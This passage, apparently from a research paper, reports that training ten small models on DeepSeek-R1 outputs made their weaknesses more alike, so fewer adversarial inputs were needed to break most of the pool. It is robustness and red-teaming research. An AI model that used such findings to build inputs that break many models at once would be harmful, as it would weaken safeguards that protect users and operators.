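Learning from a shared teacher thus made the models' weaknesses more alike. A third pool contained ten small models. During training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs, the number of inputs needed to break 85% of this pool fell by 15.0%, while the models' individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. All these counts are upper limits, because the search may miss an input that would break more models at once.
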